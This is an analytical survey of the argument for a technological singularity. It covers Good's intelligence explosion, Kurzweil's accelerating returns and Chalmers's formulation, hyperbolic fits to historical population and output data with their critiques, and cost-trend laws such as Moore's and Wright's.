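# Exponential technological progress and the case for a rapid transition beyond human-level civilisation

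## The argument and the kinds of growth it depends on

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Many measures of technology have followed this pattern for decades. The best-known is the number of transistors on Intel's processors, which doubled about every two years for some four decades from the early 1970s. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists have argued that such growth will continue or speed up until machines are better than people at inventing things, and that civilisation will then move far past the human level within years or decades. They often call this period the technological singularity, a time when technology advances so fast that it transforms human life in ways no one can predict. Anders Sandberg noted in *Models of singularity extended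 abstract* (2011) that the word has so many other meanings that some critics want to drop it.

Supporters differ over details, but the full argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Technology has grown exponentially, or faster, for a long time. Long historical series of population and output test this claim, as do cost and performance records for single technologies.
2. The cause is that technology helps people make more technology. Mathematical models show what growth such a loop can produce, and data on research effort show how strong the loop has been.
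3. This growth will continue at least until machines do research better than people. Measurements of AI systems bear on how near that point is.
4. Progress then speeds up greatly. Here the evidence comes from models of research that supplies its own researchers, from records of how much AI already contributes to building AI, and from economic data on whatever else might hold things back.
5. Physical limits lie far above the present level. This is a matter for calculation.
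6. So a short period could carry civilisation far beyond the human level.

The conclusion depends less on the long record of growth than its place at the top of the list suggests. If machines came to outperform human researchers, it would make little difference whether steady growth or a lucky discovery had led to them. The record is mostly useful for estimating when this might happen and for judging whether the feedback between old and new technology is real. The conclusion depends far more on the claim that progress would speed up greatly once machines outperformed human researchers, which can't be tested directly against history.

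### Who made the argument

Ulam's 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann*, contains an early use of the word "singularity" in this sense. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The obituary gives no mechanism or date, and does not make clear which man said what.

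The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had described the process as early as 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

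Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. Without it, he expected the world to get "a glut of technical riches" that it never properly absorbed.

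The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that ordinary technological progress follows a law, which he named the "law of accelerating returns" in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, people use the methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and now design on computers that work out many of the details. The 2001 essay also argues that success attracts money and talent, which adds a second layer of growth, and that when a particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, a new one takes over and growth continues.

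Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the century's first years. That total assumes that progress runs throughout each decade at the rate it reaches only at the decade's end. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years, and the "century of progress" he expected in 25 calendar years falls to 67 years' worth. This correction barely weakens his case, because 15,000 years is still a great deal. It is harder to say whether an overall rate of progress exists at all. Kurzweil measured it by the gaps between major changes of method and between historical milestones, so the figure depends on which changes one counts.

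### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument in steps that make clear exactly what a critic has to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step is conditional on nothing intervening, whether a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop.

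He offered two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. By contrast, whoever gets a learning algorithm to human level can keep improving it.

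The last step, from AI+ to AI++, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising point for opponents to challenge. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would be only about 21%. If every generation instead gained 10%, intelligence would reach almost 14,000 times its starting level after a hundred generations. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

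Some psychologists deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers replied that the argument requires only a capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. Which abilities would then grow explosively is an open question, though science seems a likelier candidate than happiness.

He was cautious about dates, allowing centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, though he thought years would not be an unreasonable guess for the later steps. The philosophical argument therefore leaves the date of the transition open, even where it suggests that the transition would be fast.

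### Two claims that can come apart

Kurzweil and Good made different claims, though they are often cited for the same conclusion. Kurzweil described technology as a whole, in which many technologies compound together, each using the products of the others. Good described one feedback loop, in which machine intelligence designs better machine intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky separated the two in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), along with a third idea that he traced to Vinge, that nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do. The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's chip trend smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that those machines won't affect the trend.

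Kurzweil could be right about exponential hardware growth even if Good is wrong about an intelligence explosion. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge's notes for a talk on how the singularity might fail to happen, contains an example. If the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, hardware that doubles in power every two years would add only a fixed amount to software's effectiveness in each two-year period. Kurzweil's hardware charts would still be accurate, but there would be no explosion.

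The reverse is possible too. Progress in chips, aircraft and medicine could nearly stop while machines on existing hardware found better and better algorithms for designing their successors. Chalmers leaned this way, at least in thinking that software was a bigger obstacle to AI than hardware and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

This distinction affects what counts as evidence. Falling solar panel prices support Kurzweil's argument but have almost no bearing on Good's loop, and a decade of disappointing economic growth would count against Kurzweil far more than against Good. People still confuse the two arguments. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's view than to Good's.

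The two claims meet at the point where machines overtake people. Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when that would happen, and relied on superhuman intelligence for what came next. The argument as a whole has the same structure. Kurzweil's growth brings technology to that point, and Good's loop drives progress from there.

### Five patterns of growth

"Accelerating" can describe several kinds of curve that lead to very different values later on. In the table, five of them start at a value of 1 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously.

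| Pattern | Rule | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 0.1 every year | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Exponential | Growth rate stays at 10% | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 403 |
| Super-exponential (one example) | Growth rate doubles every 20 years | 1.73 | 2.88 | 17.9 | about 5,750 | about 590 million |
| Hyperbolic | Growth rate rises in proportion to the level | 2.00 | 10.0 | none | none | none |
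| Logistic | Growth rate falls towards zero as the level nears 100 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 7.08 | 36.5 | 81.2 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate keeps falling. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and the quantity in the table doubles about every seven years while the pattern lasts. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises, so doubling times shrink. Kurzweil claimed that computing grew this way. He found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end, and he called the pattern "double" exponential growth. A quantity growing double exponentially is still finite at every date, and Kurzweil accepted that his singularity involves no mathematical break.

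Hyperbolic growth is the super-exponential pattern whose formula breaks down at a finite date. The formula in the table is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), where *t* is the number of years. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. Year 10 is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the formula gives an infinite value. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then, and it gives no meaningful value for year 20.

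Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's version of this for computers, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work by its designers, who are themselves machines running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers replied that infinite speed is physically impossible, but that the process might still run until it reached physical limits, and he saw no reason to think human brains are anywhere near those. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed the formal models and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

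Logistic growth follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its rate depends on how much growth has already happened and how much room remains, which is why it describes rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics and the spread of new products. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks it describes technology too, and that any growth that now looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve and will eventually level off.

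For a long time, the data cannot show whether growth is exponential or logistic. In the table, the logistic and exponential values are 4% apart after twenty years, by which time each quantity has grown about sevenfold. That gap would be invisible on a graph and smaller than ordinary measurement error. When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that it resembles in its early stages is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap is 1% when *p* is one hundredth, 11% at a tenth and 100% at the halfway point. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, judged that most people would notice a gap of 15%, which appears at 13% of the ceiling. In his example, cumulative oil production in the United States, an exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, and the two diverged only afterwards.

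Modis went further and argued that any growth process with a serious effect on society must already have reached about a tenth of its ceiling, which would limit further growth to about tenfold and rule out a singularity. This is much less convincing. He based it on three cases (oil, transistors and world population), and for transistors he constrained the fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the ceiling was partly assumed. The logistic formula does not tie a technology's importance to its share of the ceiling. A technology could reshape society even if its ceiling were a million times its present level.

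Kurzweil replied to the S-curve objection that one S-curve follows another, as transistors followed vacuum tubes. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve. Both claims can be true. Kurzweil and Modis agree that growth eventually ends but disagree about whether it ends before or after machines overtake people, and the shape of the curve so far is not enough to tell which.

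### Why an exponential has no knee

Popular accounts often say that technology has reached, or will soon reach, the "knee" of the exponential curve, where slow growth turns explosive. Kurzweil said this in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) quoted him and objected that exponential curves do not have knees, and Modis made the same point.

Moving an exponential forward by *s* years multiplies every value on it by the same constant, because e^(*r*(*t* + *s*)) equals e^(*rs*) times e^(*rt*), where *r* is the growth rate. Every stretch of the curve is therefore an enlarged copy of every earlier stretch of the same length. A graph of the exponential in the table up to year 60 seems to take off around year 40, at 14% of its final height. If the graph ends at year 40 instead, the take-off seems to come around year 20, again at 14% of the final height. The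 writer Kevin Kelly observed on his website The Technium that the moment of take-off will therefore always seem to be "just about now". On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line with no apparent take-off.

A constant growth rate, then, cannot by itself cause a sudden transition. Either the growth rate must rise, as in the super-exponential and hyperbolic rows of the table, or steady growth must carry some quantity across a threshold that matters for a reason other than the shape of the curve. Kurzweil unintentionally gave an example of such a threshold. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public missed it. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everybody noticed because the network was now big enough to affect ordinary people.

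Good's argument combines the two kinds of growth. Machines may approach human ability in research at a steady pace, but once they pass it, the growth rate could begin to rise. Whether it would rise, and by how much, depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

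## Ten thousand years of population and output figures

Growth rates have risen before, most clearly in world population. In 1960 three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at dates between the time of Christ and 1958. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve that matched the estimates to within about 7%:

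*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling therefore takes about half the remaining time. The formula gives an infinite population in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and the three researchers jokingly chose Friday 13 November as the date. The formula gave more than 200 billion people for 1 January 2026. The chosen date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

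In most species crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger human population grows faster, because people communicate and cooperate and so cope better with nature together. Their formula gives a date when the population would become infinite, and they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. They did not expect the population to become infinite, and used the result to argue for birth control.

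*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The main reason is that women had fewer children, with the average falling from about five in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor argues that as technology improved, skills paid better, so parents had fewer children and invested more in educating each one.

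Total population fell below the curve much later than the growth rate did. In 1987, when the population reached 5 billion, the formula gives 4.7 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994. By 1999, when it reached 6 billion, it had fallen below the formula's figure of at least 6.6 billion. So for about 25 years after growth began to slow, a chart of total population would still have seemed to confirm the formula.

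### How people and ideas could drive each other

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause for the pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His argument has four steps.

1. Technology limits population. The amount of land is fixed, so extra people lower income per person. Whenever income rises above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back. In the long run, better technology therefore supports more people instead of making them richer.
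2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas.
3. Everyone can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a field or a plough. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
4. Population keeps pace with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size too.

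In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) model output as *TN*^α, where *T* is the level of technology, *N* is population, and α is less than 1 because land is scarce. If output per person stays at subsistence, *N* must rise in proportion to *T*^(1/(1 − α)). If technology grows at the rate *bN*, population then grows at the rate *bN*/(1 − α), which produces a hyperbola like the one from 1960. A population of 100 million grows at ten times the rate of a population of 10 million, and so adds a hundred times as many people each year.

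Kremer also tested his model without using world totals. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas off from Eurasia and Africa, Australia from Asia, Tasmania from Australia, and little Flinders Island from Tasmania. If his model is right, regions with more land, and so more people, should have progressed faster. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming and cities, followed by Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania had a few thousand people and simpler tools, and the Flinders Islanders had died out.

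The order matches the model's prediction, and five regions would fall into that order by chance only once in 120 times. But larger landmasses also have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate. The geographer Jared Diamond has argued that such differences, along with the ease of spreading crops from east to west, explain much of Eurasia's lead. The test supports a link between size and progress, but cannot show that the number of inventors was the cause.

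Some social scientists object that the world's people were not one connected population in the year 1, when nobody in Tasmania could learn anything from China. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a belt from the Atlantic to the Pacific, across which crops, ploughs and ironworking spread. Tasmania's roughly 4,000 inhabitants made almost no difference to the total. This answers the objection well for population, but it also means that the world series mostly describes one region.

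Korotayev and Malkov extended the model to economic output. They found that the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973 follow a steeper curve, in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the time remaining before a singular date, 23 July 2005, when it becomes infinite. They emphasised that their model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the data, but this is easy to achieve with figures that rise so steeply, because the last few values dominate the calculation. The ordinary hyperbola accounts for 99.6% of the variation in output and has a singular date of 1987. For population, two curves that each account for more than 99.6% of the variation have singular dates of 2014 and 2065.

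*Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) surveys explanations of the pattern and concludes that complicated models describe the data no better than a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers, and that the mechanism remains unexplained. The first conclusion is right, but the second seems too harsh on Kremer, whose mechanism at least led to a separate prediction that came true.

### One acceleration or several eras

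In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the geophysicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population, world output and stock prices, and concluded that all three pointed to a singularity in 2052, plus or minus 10 years. Their simpler fits were much less precise. Dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fitted the population figures tolerably, and a fit with the date left free gave 2078. They narrowed the range by adding oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, but this adds more parameters to fit a short, noisy series. They interpreted the date as a sign of an abrupt change in the pattern of growth, and thought the change might already have begun, since population growth had peaked around 1970.

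The economist Robin Hanson instead proposed that history consists of a few long eras, each with steady exponential growth much faster than in the era before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version has three eras.

| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
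|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His model should fit better, because it has many more adjustable parameters.

The date of 2020 for industry looks odd because the model treats the change from farming to industry as very gradual, with the new era contributing more than the old one only from that year. At that midpoint, the model's growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year, which would double output in 12 or 13 years. Output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, the last of which doubles every 15 years, closer to the observed doubling time.

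To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed it would differ from the present one about as much as past eras differed from their predecessors. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 150. Comparing hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains gave a third factor of about 160. Another change of this size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the four-exponential version, the same reasoning gives a doubling time from under three weeks to four years.

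The timing of the next era is even less certain. If the industrial era multiplied output as much as the hunting or farming era did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson tested both versions of his model by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. This is decent evidence that his method can forecast growth within an era, but little evidence that it can forecast when a new one will start, because he had only two economic transitions to learn from, or three counting animal brains.

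### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added randomness to models of accelerating growth. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have lasting effects, because an economy that falls behind also grows more slowly afterwards. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), divides the growth rate of gross world product into three parts: one that rises with the size of the economy, a constant that allows for decay, and a random shock at every moment. The first part is *sY*^*B*, where *Y* is output and *s* and *B* are estimated from the data. If *B* is above zero, larger economies tend to grow faster. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 for the period from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so a tenfold increase in output multiplies this part of the growth rate by about 3.5.

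In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible rather than practically certain. These figures depend on the form of the equation, which is the most doubtful part of the model.

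When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series, most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the simulated range. The model did much worse when he fitted it only to the figures before each date and compared its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier figures. Recent growth has been slower than predicted, and the four latest figures, all since 1990, were unusually low.

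The forecast date for infinite output also depends on where the data end. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. With data up to 2019 it was 2047, again about three decades after the series ended. The choice of series matters even more. The same equation gives 2175 when fitted to population, and when it is fitted to income per person, the typical path reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

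| Fit | Series | Date of infinite value |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1–1958 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 years |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, 1–1973 | 2014 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Output, 1–1973 | 2005.6 |
| Hanson, hyperbola for comparison | Output, 2 million BC–2000 | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output and stock prices to about 2000 | 2052 ± 10 years |
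| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 ± 16 years (median) |
| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2175 (median) |

Four of the seven dates have already passed, so I would put little weight on the other three.

Roodman's theoretical argument is stronger than his date. Standard economic models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman asked what happens if people reinvest output in everything that produces it, including research and population. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and produce 1 unit of output. If all four double, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and technology makes them twice as productive. The larger output allows a larger increase in the next round, when all four triple and output rises ninefold, to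 36. In a version where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. Roodman concluded that long-run growth is unstable and could either explode or collapse.

### How much of the early record is guesswork

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged this line of work in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the early figures are mostly guesses, and that a few one-off jumps, above all the industrial revolution, explain the record as well as smooth acceleration does.

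The way researchers built the figures supports the first part of his objection. Roodman's output for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For most dates before 1500 he assumed that income per person rose along with population, so the output series adds little information to the population series. The economist Brad De Long, whose figures Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship that held between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used De Long's data and found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. Some of that pattern may come from De Long's method, which assigns higher incomes to periods of faster population growth.

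The population estimates are uncertain too. A database that Roodman used puts the uncertainty at plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. The formula from 1960 implies about 95 million people in the year 1. A standard historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones gives 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million.

These differences are large enough to change whether growth appears to have accelerated before modern times. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 300 million in the year 1 and 600 million in the mid-seventeenth century, the population grew by about 0.04% a year in both periods, with no acceleration. If there were only 170 million in the year 1, the growth rate roughly doubled after that date, from just under 0.04% to about 0.075%. Archaeological reconstructions for single regions don't settle the matter either. Most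 show a sharp rise around the start of intensive farming, and many then show flat or falling numbers, which looks more like a jump than a gradual acceleration.

Roodman checked how errors in the early data would affect his result. Scaling the early figures down moved his median date to 2050, and scaling them up moved it to 2043. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, by amounts that shrank smoothly towards the present. This shows that the date is not sensitive to a general over- or underestimate, but leaves open what would happen if the acceleration before 1700 were an illusion.

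Roodman replied to Garfinkel in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. But he argued that anyone who proposes a curve must say how chance events push history away from it, since otherwise any curve could be said to fit. He also pointed out that any positive effect of the economy's size on its growth rate still leads to a singularity. This is mathematically correct, but a very small effect could put the date thousands of years away, and Garfinkel disputes whether the early data show any effect at all. Roodman's own model also failed to predict nineteenth-century growth, which fits better with a sudden jump in growth.

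In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, considered accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous reading of the data. He added that a history of separate jumps raises the question of whether there could be another. I think Garfinkel's objection defeats the forecast dates, but not the possibility of much faster growth. A further speed-up is expected if growth accelerates smoothly, but if it comes in jumps, someone has to identify what would cause the next one.

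### Charts of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended the argument back past the beginning of life. He collected lists of major events in evolution and technology, and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted curves to two lists of milestones, which include the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the emergence of democracy. The curve for one list gives 2.054/(2029 − *t*) milestones per year, where *t* is the year, and becomes infinite in 2029. The curve for the other becomes infinite in 2027. They explained the pattern by supposing that new things arise from combinations of existing ones,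 so the number of possibilities grows explosively. They also showed that if such a process moves in separate steps, as real invention does, it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

Modis, who had compiled one of the lists, objected that people remember recent events better and choose more of them. Kurzweil answered that he had used 15 lists from different sources and found the same trend. Using many lists would help if their errors were independent, but all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date and knew far more about recent centuries than about the Precambrian.

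The fitted formula shows how easily this bias could produce the whole pattern. It implies about 4.7 milestones for every tenfold reduction in the time left before 2029, so the period from 10 billion to 1 billion years before that date contains as many milestones as the period from 1,000 to 100 years before it. Anyone who gave each of these periods similar attention when summarising the past would draw the same line, even if important events had happened at a constant rate. The formula also implies that by December 2026 milestones should be arriving about once a year, each supposedly in the same class as the Cambrian explosion, which is hard to believe even with AI advancing as fast as it is.

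Patents are a better guide because nobody has to choose which ones to remember. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since. Changes in laws and business habits can distort patent counts, but this series shows no sign of a singularity in the late 2020s.

### When population growth no longer follows output

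World output has stopped accelerating too. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) found that its growth rate was settling towards a constant, and put the 2014 rate at 2.7%. In the richest countries, income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that falling birth rates can explain why growth stopped accelerating and has been steady since 1880. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Once richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer led to more people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he added that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. The essayist Scott Alexander also blamed slower population growth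 in *1960* (2019), named after the year in which, he wrote, the singularity was cancelled. He suggested that AI might restart the acceleration by letting people use money to create more researchers.

Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. If the number of people sets the pace of invention, income growth should have slowed. A likely reason it didn't is that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people, and rich countries moved a growing share of their workers into research. They can't do that forever, so this explanation implies that growth will eventually slow unless something else supplies researchers.

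Machines that could do research would make up for the missing population growth. A company with more revenue could buy more computers and run more automated researchers on them, much as a good harvest once allowed a village to raise more children. Raising a child to adulthood takes about 20 years and adding a computer takes far less, so growth could feed back on itself much faster than before. The historical figures can't show how much faster, because the pace of past growth depended on human generations and the supply of farmland. They also can't show whether shortages of energy, materials or experimental results would slow the machines down, which is a question for economic models of automated labour.

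## Performance and cost records of individual technologies

Estimates of ancient population and output are largely guesswork, but companies and engineers have recorded the prices and performance of many modern technologies year by year. These records allow a stricter test of whether technology grows exponentially. A researcher can set aside the later part of a series, forecast it from the earlier part, and measure the error.

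### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The physicist Carver Mead named this observation Moore's law, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). Researchers now also apply the name to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

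Wright's law dates from 1936, when the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever built, doubled. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright thought costs fell because workers became more efficient as they gained experience and better tools. He considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, but later researchers applied his law to whole technologies, including new designs.

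Under Moore's law, the cost of a technology depends only on the date, whereas under Wright's law it depends on cumulative production. If Wright's law holds, a country that expanded production faster would also reduce costs faster.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grows by 40% a year. Cumulative production then also grows by 40% a year, or 0.485 doublings. Each year the cost is multiplied by 0.8^0.485, or 0.897, a fall of about 10%. Plotted against time, the cost would follow Moore's law exactly.

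If cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is cumulative production, and *x* grows as e^(*gt*), then cost falls as e^(−*wgt*). The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in the 1970s.

Moore's law and Wright's law diverge only when production stops growing exponentially. If annual production in the example levelled off, the cost would still fall by 66% over the next ten years under Moore's law. Under Wright's law it would fall by 35%, and by the tenth year it would be falling by little more than 2% a year.

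Ordinary markets rarely show clearly how much production experience lowers costs, partly because falling prices also cause people to buy more. War production is more informative, because governments order weapons whatever they cost. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite research on military products in the Second World War, in which growing experience and the passage of time each contributed about half of the fall in cost. If that is typical, faster production would speed up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone implies.

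### What the large databases show

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six proposed laws against cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. The paper repeatedly fits the laws to the data up to a certain year and compares their forecasts with what happened next.

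Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two probably performed similarly for the reason Sahal gave, that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that the researchers dropped it. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again had only a slight advantage, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

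Bill Gates said that exponential improvement was rare and that computing had spoiled people's expectations. Nagy and colleagues found that many other technologies also improved exponentially, but more slowly than computing.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined 66 cost series and found statistically significant improvement in 53. The other 13 included crude oil, petrol, American maize and nuclear electricity. The table gives the paper's rates for some of the technologies that improved.

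| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

Over twenty years at these rates, the cost of a transistor would fall by a factor of about 22,000, the cost of a solar panel by a factor of 7, and the cost of milk by a third.

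Energy sources also differ in how their costs have changed. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no clear trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. Over roughly the same period, the price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

Exponential improvement is common, but the rate of improvement matters far more than the shape of the curve. Improving technologies are also probably overrepresented in these databases, because Farmer and Lafond mostly chose series for which data were available, and people are less likely to keep long records of products that failed.

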